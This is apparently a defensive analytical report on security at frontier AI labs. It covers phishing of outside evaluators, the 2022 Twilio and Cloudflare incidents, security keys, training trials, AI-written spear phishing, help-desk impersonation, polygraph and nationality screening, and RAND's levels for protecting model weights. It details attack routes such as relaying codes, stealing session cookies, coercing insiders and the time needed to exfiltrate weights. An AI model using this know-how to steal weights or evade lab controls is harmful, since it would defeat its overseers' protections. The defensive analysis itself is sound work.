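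The labs can afford far more protection than their outside advisers. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence on state-backed threats, as saying that Big Tech is targeted "in the same way" as countries. The chief executive has a commercial interest in that view, but OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, which suggests that it takes the threat seriously. A think tank with thirty employees can't hire a counterintelligence team, and may have only one person who looks after its computers alongside other office duties.

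Working habits make the problem worse. Think tanks publish their experts' email addresses and biographies because they want strangers to contact them, and answering unfamiliar officials and journalists is part of an expert's job. University researchers often have several affiliations and accounts, and read drafts on their own laptops. Universities also have to let thousands of students and visitors onto their networks. Law firms, which TA419 has also targeted, are more used to secrecy but hold the confidential plans of many clients.

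Attackers can also use a stolen account to reach the lab. If they send a link from an evaluator's usual address, in the middle of a discussion about test results, a lab engineer has no obvious reason to doubt it. North Korean hackers reached the cryptocurrency exchange DMM Bitcoin in much the same way, through one of its suppliers.

The evidence that people outside AI labs are easier to phish than lab staff is mostly inferred from separate campaigns. SweetSpecter's emails never reached OpenAI's work inboxes, while some of TA419's reached policy experts, but the two groups sent different kinds of message. Nobody has published a comparison of how often labs and policy organisations fall for the same phishing message.

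Labs could reduce the risk cheaply by paying for their evaluators' passkeys or security keys. They could also publish an address where anyone can check whether a message comes from the lab. The think-tank analyst who received the February email could then have forwarded it to Anthropic and had an answer the same day. This works only if someone at the lab answers quickly, even when most queries are about genuine emails.

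If evaluators could read the most sensitive material only on the lab's computers and take away only their conclusions, their own inboxes would contain little to steal. But without their own notes, they would struggle to prove later that the lab had misrepresented their findings, and the lab could watch everything they looked at. A government body or a foundation could instead provide secure computers that the evaluators control. That would cost more and add another organisation to protect, but the evaluators could keep their evidence.

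## One phishing campaign at Twilio and Cloudflare, 2022

In July 2022, hackers sent text messages to employees of two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, with links to fake copies of the companies' login pages. Some employees at each company typed in their passwords. The hackers got into Twilio's internal systems and reached customer data. They failed at Cloudflare because every application there required a hardware security key as well as a password.

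Neither company is an AI lab, but TA419's emails to AI policy experts in 2026 led to much the same kind of page.

### The texts

Twilio sells software that businesses use to send texts and check logins. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), its current and former employees received hundreds of messages in mid-July, supposedly from its IT department, about expired passwords or changed schedules. Links in the messages led to imitations of Okta, a service that many companies use to manage staff logins. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the hackers in its systems on 9 August. The hackers affected 209 of its more than 270,000 customers.

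At Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, at least 76 employees received similar texts within a minute on 20 July. The hackers had registered the fake page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring of lookalike names to detect it. Three employees entered their passwords. Cloudflare later found login attempts in its records that used the correct passwords but failed the security key check (Cloudflare, 2022).

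Twilio was an unusually useful target because it helps other companies check who is logging in. The hackers added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* reports that Twilio also delivered text-message codes for some of Okta's customers, and that it told Okta the hackers had accessed data relevant to Okta. A lab whose staff log in with texted codes therefore relies on the employees of a messaging company it has probably never vetted.

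### Why a code can be relayed and a key's answer cannot

A code-generating app and the company's server share a secret number. Each uses this number and the current time to calculate a short code, which usually changes every 30 seconds. A correct code shows that somebody has the employee's phone, but it contains no information about the page where the employee typed it.

Like TA419's later page, the fake page immediately relayed each password and code to the hackers, so they could use the code on the real login page before it expired. The real website receives what looks like an ordinary login.

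A security key works differently. When an employee registers one with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. The private number stays inside the device. The website keeps the public number, which can check a signature made with the private one but cannot produce one. Each login then takes four steps:

1. The website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the page it is actually connected to.
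3. The key looks for a private number registered to that address. If it has one, the employee touches the key, and it signs the challenge and the address together.
4. The website checks the signature and checks that the address is its own.

On a fake page, the browser gives the key the fake address. The key has no private number for that address, so it doesn't answer. The hackers can pass along a challenge from the real website, but any signature would also cover the fake address, and the real website would reject it. Changing the address afterwards would make the signature invalid. An employee who is fooled by the page therefore still can't give the hackers a signature they can use.

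This works only if the account accepts no weaker login method. If employees can fall back on a texted code when they forget their key, an attacker can use a fake page to tell them the key has failed and ask for the code. Cloudflare did not use such codes.

### What the comparison proves

The strongest evidence comes from Cloudflare alone. The hackers had three correct passwords, tried to use them and could not get past the key.

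The comparison between the two companies is weaker evidence, because they differed in other ways. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts almost at once. Within two minutes its security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake page, and within eight it had warned all staff. Twilio learned of its intrusion more than two weeks after the texts began. It has not disclosed how many employees gave away their passwords, or exactly what staff needed to log in at the time. It probably relied on codes, since outside researchers found that the same campaign collected them and Twilio gave all its staff security keys afterwards.

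A fast response alone would probably not have protected Cloudflare, because hackers relaying codes as employees typed them would have needed only seconds to log in. Cloudflare suspended affected accounts as it found them but did not reset the three stolen passwords until 47 minutes after the first reports.

A caller, probably from the same group, had already talked a Twilio employee into giving up a login on 29 June. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours, but it introduced security keys only after the phishing texts had also succeeded.

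Google similarly told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had successfully phished the work account of any of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. This is an old company statement about "reported or confirmed" takeovers, so it leaves out any that Google missed. In 2022 Cloudflare also said it had seen no successful phishing since introducing keys. Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial, perhaps because no company wants to be in the group without keys.

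### What training achieves

Most large companies also train their staff to spot phishing, and many send fake phishing emails as a test. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page of advice. Researchers have run proper trials of this training.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, over eight months in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. The hospital system had randomly divided them into five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training after clicking, while the control group saw only an error message. On average, the click rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group.

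The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of staff clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a fake notice about a change to the holiday policy. Over the eight months, 56% clicked at least once. Staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

Lowering the click rate by 1.7 percentage points barely helps against an attacker who needs only one victim. If 50 employees receive an email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. Reducing each person's chance to 8.3% lowers that to 98.7%.

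The result was poor partly because few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that training did harm. The trial covered 14,733 employees of a large company with logistics, finance, transport and IT businesses. The company sent each of them eight fake phishing emails over 15 months, and randomly chose half to see a training page if they fell for one. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. In a questionnaire completed by only 151 employees, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, which may explain the difference.

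The trials differ on whether training helps slightly or hurts, perhaps partly because they tested different types of training. Lain and his colleagues tested an optional page of text. People in the hospital trial who completed several such pages also did worse afterwards. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) followed 4,554 employees through three fake phishing emails in six weeks. Ho and colleagues summarise it as finding that training helped a little, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. Most of the benefit may come from reminding people that phishing exists, which a lab could do with much less effort.

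AI engineers may be harder to fool than hospital or logistics staff. But these were bulk emails, and a spy targeting one engineer would write a more convincing one.

### Reporting works better

Lain and colleagues found two measures that helped much more. A short warning at the top of a suspicious email cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, and a longer explanation worked no better. But the company put these warnings only on its fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. A filter also can't add a warning unless it detects something suspicious, and it would probably have detected nothing in TA419's opening invitations.

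The other measure was a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if a campaign reached 100 people, between 8 and 25 would report it, probably including one in the first five minutes. In the last five months of the trial, employees reported emails from 252 real phishing campaigns, which totaled 28,830 emails. Software sorted the reports first, which left the IT department about 1.5 emails a day to judge. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those who heard that they had caught something reported more.

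Cloudflare never discourages its staff from reporting too much, even though more than 90% of what they report turns out to be harmless. It also did not reprimand the three employees who typed in their passwords during the 2022 phishing campaign.

The campaigns against AI staff and policy experts had so few targets that a lab can't count on someone reporting the email. Employees who used computers most in their jobs reported 22% of the fake emails. At that rate, there is about a 29% chance that none of the five people who receive an email will report it. A lab should therefore respond to even a single report by searching everyone's inbox for similar messages and asking the likely targets about their personal accounts.

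### Emails written by AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-written phishing on 101 volunteers recruited around universities. The software looked up each person online and wrote an email about that person's work. The best follow-up, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), tested 7,741 staff at a German university. The table gives the share who clicked.

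| Type of email | 101 volunteers, 2024 | 7,741 university staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, from AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, from a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, from AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, from AI with human edits | 56% | Not tested |

Each group in the 2024 study had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a 54% result could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 73%. The volunteers had also told the researchers their field of study and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", which probably made them more likely to click.

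The German study was more realistic. Its software started with only an email address and used small models that an attacker could run privately. Each email cost about $0.03. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates.

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. The personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. Among people with an online presence, between 5.6% and 7.6% clicked the generic AI email, depending on how much was known about them. Within this group, personalisation raised clicks by about half.

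The two studies also had different results on whether people still write better phishing emails than AI. In the 2024 study, the human experts sent one email to their whole group. In the other, the German researcher wrote a separate email for each target and did far better than the software. Both studies used models much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so the human advantage has probably shrunk or disappeared.

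AI-written phishing emails may change little for an AI lab's most important researchers. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write each email by hand, and an intelligence service could always spend that much time on each of ten people. As with AI-run recruitment conversations, the change matters more for junior staff and contractors. Clumsy writing is no longer a useful warning sign, but a security key works just as well against a well-written email.

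AI can also help defenders. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. But 18 genuine emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The filter could wrongly flag as many as 15% of genuine emails, which would make it impractical for a busy inbox.

### What keys do not stop

A security key protects the login, so attackers look for ways to get in without logging in, such as malicious files. The page that fooled three Cloudflare employees would also have offered remote-control software to anyone who got past the step asking for a code, but none of the three got that far. Someone who controls a logged-in laptop can read whatever its owner can. The best defense, as with the coding tests that fake recruiters send, is to open unfamiliar files in isolation.

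Attackers can also steal the session cookie of someone who has already logged in. Accounts used by software rely on similar stored credentials, which work without anyone touching a security key. In November 2023, hackers got into Cloudflare's internal wiki and source code using credentials that had been stolen in an earlier breach at Okta and that Cloudflare had failed to replace. Short sessions limit the damage, as does requiring the key again before sensitive actions. After the 2022 attack, Twilio made its sessions renew more often.

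Attackers can also get around a security key by persuading an employee to approve a rogue application. The employee logs in to the real website with the real key, then clicks to let an outside program read mail or files. In August 2025 Google disclosed that hackers had copied business contact details from one of its customer databases. It linked the theft to a campaign in which callers posing as IT support talked employees into approving such a program, but it gave few details of its own case. A lab can prevent most of these attacks by letting only administrators approve new applications.

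### Calls to the help desk

People lose their security keys, so every company needs a way to let in an employee who doesn't have one. An attacker can phone the help desk, pretend to be such an employee, and ask it to reset the password and register a new key. If the help desk agrees, the attacker can log in as that employee.

The British retailer Marks & Spencer suffered an attack of this kind in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the hackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", using the details of a real person, and that a third party was involved. He did not describe the steps, but press reports said the hackers tricked an outside help desk into resetting a password. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks and expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance and savings.

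Questions about a birthday or staff number are a poor defence, since a serious attacker will have looked up the answers. Recognising a voice is not much better now that AI can imitate one. These procedures are stronger:

- Give every employee two keys from the start, and tell them to keep one at home. Losing a key then rarely requires a call.
- Have the help desk hang up and call back on a number already in the company's records, provided nobody has changed it recently.
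- Reset accounts with access to model weights or unpublished research only in person, with identification and a second member of staff to approve it.
- Send a notice to the employee's other devices and to their manager, and wait a day before the new key opens anything sensitive.
- Hold outside help desks to the same rules, and test them with unannounced calls.

These rules will mostly inconvenience real employees. An engineer who loses both keys on a trip may lose several days of work, so a lab could offer a temporary account with email but no access to research. Senior staff will sometimes demand an exception. The person answering the phone has to know that the lab will support them if they refuse, because an impostor would probably pose as someone senior and in a hurry.

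## Screening employees with the polygraph and by nationality

A security key confirms that the right employee has logged in, but not whether that employee also works for someone else. Some US government agencies look for such people with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while a person answers questions. Some technology executives would rather hire only Americans. Spies are so rare that either method, even if fairly accurate, will flag mostly innocent people.

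### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example with 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumes that if an examiner tests one spy and one innocent employee, the spy gives the more suspicious reading 90% of the time. The agency still has to decide how suspicious a reading must be for an employee to fail.

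If ten of 10,000 employees are spies, a polygraph test set to catch eight of them also fails 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 16%. Only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. Requiring a stronger reaction to fail someone reduces the false alarms to 39, but the test then catches only two spies. The other eight keep their access and have a passed polygraph on file.

Police would get much better results from the same test. If half of 10,000 criminal suspects are guilty, 4,000 guilty people and about 800 innocent ones would fail at the more sensitive setting, so five out of six people who fail would be guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but guilty people make up a much larger share of the suspects than of the employees.

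The example assumes the polygraph is more accurate than it is likely to be in screening. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies that all tested people about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer, so an honest employee who is asked whether they have ever revealed secrets may start worrying about a conversation at a party. A trained spy may also know how to control the reactions that the machine records. Aldrich Ames passed two CIA polygraphs while working for Moscow.

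### When is a false alarm worth it?

An AI lab would more likely use monitoring software than a polygraph, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of them spies, and its software flags 90% of spies and 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag 4.5 spies (0.9 × 5) and about 50 innocent people (0.01 × 4,995).

| Test | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
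|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies, 10,000 staff | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 1 in 200 |
| Polygraph set to avoid false alarms, 10,000 staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 1 in 20 |
| Invented lab's alarm, 5,000 staff | 4.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 in 12 |

A one-in-12 chance that a flagged employee is a spy is far too low to justify firing them, but it does justify checking their logs, because the lab now has about 55 people to check instead of 5,000. An investigator who can quietly settle each case in half a day would finish the list in five or six weeks. If the lab instead suspended all 55 for a month, it would lose more than four person-years of work from innocent employees and warn the spies.

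A second check helps most if its errors have different causes from those of the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated, both checks would flag about four spies and, on average, fewer than one innocent person. In practice the errors are often related. An engineer whose mother is ill in Shanghai may set off three alarms by logging in at odd hours, flying out at short notice and sending a lot of money abroad.

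Even a lab with no spies would get the 50 false alarms, and an alarm that runs continuously accumulates more. If this one wrongly flagged a new random set of employees every month, it would flag more than 500 innocent people at least once within a year. The lab could count the people flagged, but it couldn't measure the 90% detection rate because it doesn't know who its spies are. It could only estimate that rate roughly, by having testers imitate a theft.

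### What the polygraph is good for

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph isn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It thought the test might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, as long as people believe it works. The Pentagon gave more than 43,000 tests in one year, mostly for screening, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When a reading looks suspicious, the examiner asks for an explanation, and many people then confess to something discreditable, which can be useful even if the reading was meaningless.

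The council also warned that an agency that trusts the test too much may relax its other precautions, and that skilled people may leave or never apply because they fear a false result. The second problem would be especially serious for an AI lab, whose researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

The evidence left the policy unsettled. In 2009, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* listed options for Congress that ranged from expanding the department's polygraph screening to abolishing it.

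AI labs mostly can't screen employees with polygraphs because a 1988 US law bans most private employers from using lie detectors, though it exempts the government. According to Senate testimony cited in Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002), wrongly failed tests harmed an estimated 400,000 workers a year before the ban. A company investigating a loss such as industrial espionage can still ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a test.

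Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reports that the FBI began using polygraphs to look for leakers in 2025. A polygraph works better for investigating a specific leak than for screening, but it is still unreliable. If one of 20 people leaked a document, a test that catches 80% of liars and fails 16% of honest people would fail about three innocent people. Someone who failed would have only about a one-in-five chance of being the leaker.

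### The China Initiative

Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to curb economic espionage and intellectual-property theft linked to China. Its targets included Xu Yanjun, the MSS officer who wanted GE's fan-blade designs. But many were academics accused of hiding Chinese affiliations or funding, most of whom were not accused of stealing anything.

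Zhou (2024), in *Chinese American scholars' courage under scrutiny cited*, cites a count of 77 cases with 148 defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only 25% of the defendants were convicted, and few of the convictions involved espionage. Zhou writes for the state-owned China Daily but takes the figures from an American civil rights group, and Yu (2024), in a Columbia law journal, also gives the total as 148 defendants. The conviction rate makes the programme look slightly worse than it was, because some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, and others were still awaiting trial.

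The two best-known prosecutions of academics failed. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, of failing to disclose ties to China in grant applications, among other offences. A court dismissed every charge in January 2022, after 371 days that Chen called a "living hell". Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback* reports that his jury could not agree, and that the judge acquitted him in September 2021 because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to deceive NASA. The judge also criticised the prosecution's case, which relied partly on false evidence, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*.

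This is roughly what one would expect, because ties to Chinese universities are common among scientists with Chinese backgrounds and theft is rare. Investigators who start from the ties will mostly find scientists who have stolen nothing.

Matthew Olsen, who led the department's National Security Division, closed the programme in February 2022. He said he had seen no sign that prejudice drove its decisions, but that the programme had contributed to a damaging perception of bias.

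Members of Congress have tried to revive the China Initiative. In September 2025 a House committee voted 34–28 for a spending package that instructed the Justice Department to restore the programme's policies, but lawmakers removed the instruction in January 2026, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0", though he added that most investigations had not led to charges, according to *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026). Without charges, outsiders can't judge how many of the investigations are justified.

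### Scientists who left

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) used the affiliations on scientific papers to trace scientists of Chinese origin who left American institutions. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to more than 2,600 in 2021, according to NextShark. In the paper's survey of about 1,300 faculty members of Chinese origin, 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

Departures were already rising before the programme began. In *重启“中国行动计划”？美国终将作茧自缚*, a hostile column in a Chinese state newspaper, Zhang (2026) puts the increase after the programme started at 75%. If that figure covers 2018 to 2021, departures grew by about 600 in the eight years before the programme and by about 1,100 in the next three. The acceleration fits the view that the programme drove people away, but the pandemic fell in the same three years and China was recruiting hard throughout. The survey may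 also be skewed, because frightened people may have been more likely to answer it.

Later work found that research suffered too. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had collaborated with people in China fell behind those who had collaborated with people in other countries, especially in citations. This comparison is stronger evidence than the total number of departures because the pandemic affected both groups.

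### How much does ancestry predict?

China accounts for a large share of known cases. The legal scholar Andrew Kim studied federal prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2020 and found that just under half of the defendants allegedly stole secrets to benefit China, according to MIT Technology Review. *‘Lack of moral character’* (Razdan, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government revoked the citizenship of Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a couple convicted of stealing trade secrets for China.

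The figures also depend on where investigators look. The share of defendants of Chinese descent rose from 17% in 1997–2009 to 52% afterwards, according to *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, which inferred ancestry from names. More theft or more attention from investigators could explain the rise. Kim found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged and significantly less likely to be convicted, which suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against them. The lower conviction rate doesn't prove bias, because defendants who stay in China can't be convicted.

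Even if the share of cases reflected the true share of spies, ancestry would be a poor test. Suppose that 1,000 of the invented lab's 5,000 employees are of Chinese descent, and that they include four of its five spies. Investigating all 1,000 would miss the fifth spy and would mean checking 250 people for each spy among them, a worse ratio than the polygraph's in the council's example.

Citizenship is no better as proof of loyalty. Jinchao Wei, an American sailor who spied for China, was a citizen with a security clearance, and the Justice Department now wants to revoke his citizenship, according to *Convicted Chinese Spy Is Among 40 People DOJ Wants Stripped of Citizenship* (Charles, 2026). Wei was born in China, so his case counts against a citizenship rule but not against suspicion based on ancestry. The cases of Ames and James Fondren, the retired Air Force officer who sold reports to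 Tai Shen Kuo, count against both.

Chinese recruiters also look well beyond people of Chinese descent. In June 2026 the Justice Department shut down websites that posed as consulting companies and offered paid research to people with national security expertise. The department says the sites were part of a China-linked operation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*). Dickson Yeo used much the same method. Recruiters like these choose people for what they know, so if a lab watches only its Chinese staff, they can approach everyone else with less risk of being caught.

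### The dispute over foreign staff

In March 2026, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, cited Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China as one of his concerns about the company. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi employee of OpenAI, that October. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire then called for the industry to focus on hiring American citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

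There is a reasonable case for screening employees by nationality. A foreign government has more power over its own citizens than over other people, particularly those whose parents still live there. Checking citizenship also costs little and takes no judgement. A lab could lose years of work to one theft, so even a small reduction in risk might be worth a lot.

Labs that excluded staff by nationality would lose many researchers. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in America were born or educated abroad. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, said in April that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and called for a faster path to citizenship for foreign staff. OpenAI benefits from hiring them, as would any lab that wants to stay ahead of China. Simon (2026), in a paper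 for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality pushes talent elsewhere and speeds up China's own research. He would keep tighter controls for clearly defined sensitive fields.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. Security experts asked the government to reverse the order, saying it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June.

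Such an order would not have affected Alfozan, because American export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. A citizens-only policy would have kept him out of OpenAI in 2025, but he was due for a citizenship interview in November 2026 and might soon have qualified under it.

American labs generally may not reject refugees or recent permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum, but later dropped the case.

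### Jacob Coxon's 90%

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. In October he said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an article in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi. The article's summary also reports his view that China can steal from and hack American AI companies. It mentions no person, document or incident. China's abilities are a reason to expect spies but don't show that anyone has found one.

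*AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he wasn't at Anthropic long enough for his shares to vest. So he had little money at stake, but also little time to see how the company handles suspected spies. News of Alfozan's arrest came out the following week and may have made Coxon look prescient, but prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying, and nothing public links his case to China.

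The estimate is still plausible, because labs are valuable targets and employ thousands of people. If each employee of a 5,000-person lab independently had a one-in-2,200 chance of being a spy, there would be a 90% chance that the lab employed at least one. Someone could therefore accept Coxon's figure and still be almost certain that any particular Chinese colleague is not a spy.

### Checking what people do

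Just Security recommends vetting employees based on their contacts and conduct, with stricter vetting for those who could do more damage. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models would answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could copy model weights would face the closest scrutiny. American rules on military exports already let some companies screen employees similarly, for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents.

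A contacts check can easily turn into a nationality check. Nearly everyone who grew up in China has regular contact with people there, and many fly home every year. A lab would get fewer false alarms by asking about commitments that most honest employees don't have, such as a contract with a state talent programme, a second employer, or money from a foreign official. Linwei Ding had an undeclared company, and Ahmad Abouammo had a luxury watch from a prince's aide. Abouammo was an American citizen, so a nationality rule would have missed him.

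A lab should ask everyone with the same access the same questions. An American who advises a Gulf investment fund may have a bigger conflict of interest than a Chinese engineer who phones her parents on Sundays. Equal treatment also matters if a lab uses interviews to judge honesty, because a Chinese researcher who knows that her interviewers suspect Chinese researchers has good reason to be nervous. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the polygraph responses expected of liars.

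California law makes some of this harder. An employer there that buys an investigative report on someone has to disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation. But the right to a copy lets people correct mistakes, such as a background check confusing two people who share a common name, which can easily happen. If the government keeps the file, somebody independent should be able to read it when an employee objects.

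Pressure on relatives is the hardest risk to check for, because an employee may have done nothing wrong when it starts. Asia Financial quotes a security analyst who warns that ties to certain countries can leave people open to exploitation "even if they do not want to cause the company harm". Asking where employees' parents live identifies who might be vulnerable, but not who is being threatened. The employee usually learns of a threat before the lab does, and will report it only if that seems safer than staying silent.

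A lab's promise to protect the jobs of employees who report contacts should therefore also cover those who report threats to relatives, and it should include visa sponsorship. The lab can also let the employee move to less sensitive work at the same pay, so that they can truthfully say they no longer have what the other government wants. These measures don't protect relatives abroad, such as a mother in Shanghai, and some employees will decide that they can only protect them by obeying that government.

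## How well AI labs guard model weights against their own staff

Screening will always miss some spies, so a lab also has to limit what any one employee can take. It can do this fairly well for model weights but much less well for training methods. The usual measure of weight security is a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier labs at about level 3, which should stop a disgruntled employee but not a foreign intelligence service.

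### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. It also sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources and describes the security a lab would need against each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that affect staff |
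|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Hardware security keys, logs of sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Few people with access to weights, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, occasional integrity tests of employees |
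| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

Level 3 is based on the assumption that an employee who acts alone is about as hard to stop as a criminal gang. An employee who works for the MSS could be much harder to stop, because the service can tell them about software flaws that nobody else knows of and how to exploit them. Level 3 might therefore stop someone like Linwei Ding but fail against a thief who has the same access and more support.

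The scale is based on expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about its highest levels than its lowest. Some thought level 3 was enough protection against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

### Bribes, threats and planted staff

Five of the 38 routes to stealing model weights that RAND lists work through people. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide who he works for and pose as a supporter of whatever the employee already believes. For example, he might tell someone who thinks AI is moving too fast about a plan to slow it down. This is a particular problem for AI labs because many of their employees have strong, well-known opinions about how the labs should behave.

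A bribe can look like an ordinary fee, as Dickson Yeo's payments did. Threats don't require a state, since even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives. An intelligence service can persuade an employee to copy one file that seems harmless, then threaten to report them for it. Herbig found that coercion was rare among known American spies, but RAND was judging what attackers could do, not how often they do it.

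A state can also train people before they apply. RAND argues that many employers look for similar candidates, so an intelligence service needs only small adjustments for each employer. An agent with a good doctorate in machine learning could presumably apply to every frontier lab.

RAND's examples of planted staff are weaker than this argument. Kim Philby fits, because Soviet intelligence recruited him years before he joined British intelligence (RAND places him in MI5, but he worked for MI6). Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer, is a poor example because her case did not establish that China had placed her at the company. In 2012 a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage.

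The remaining two routes involve investors and executives, so checks on engineers would not catch them. An investor can promote a partnership that happens to give a foreign institution access, or executives can secretly agree to provide it.

### How long it takes to steal a model

The best protection for model weights is their size, which makes them slow to send. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up about 1 terabyte. Sending it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 22 hours.

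| Outgoing speed | Model weights (1 terabyte) | A collection of documents (1 gigabyte) | One design document (1 megabyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 80 seconds | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 13 minutes | Less than 1 second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |

A lab can put its weights behind a connection too slow to steal them through. A thief also has to share that connection with legitimate traffic. If they can use only a tenth of a 10-megabit link without anyone noticing, the theft takes three months, by which time the lab may have a better model. The speed limit has to be set in hardware, because a corrupt administrator could change a software setting.

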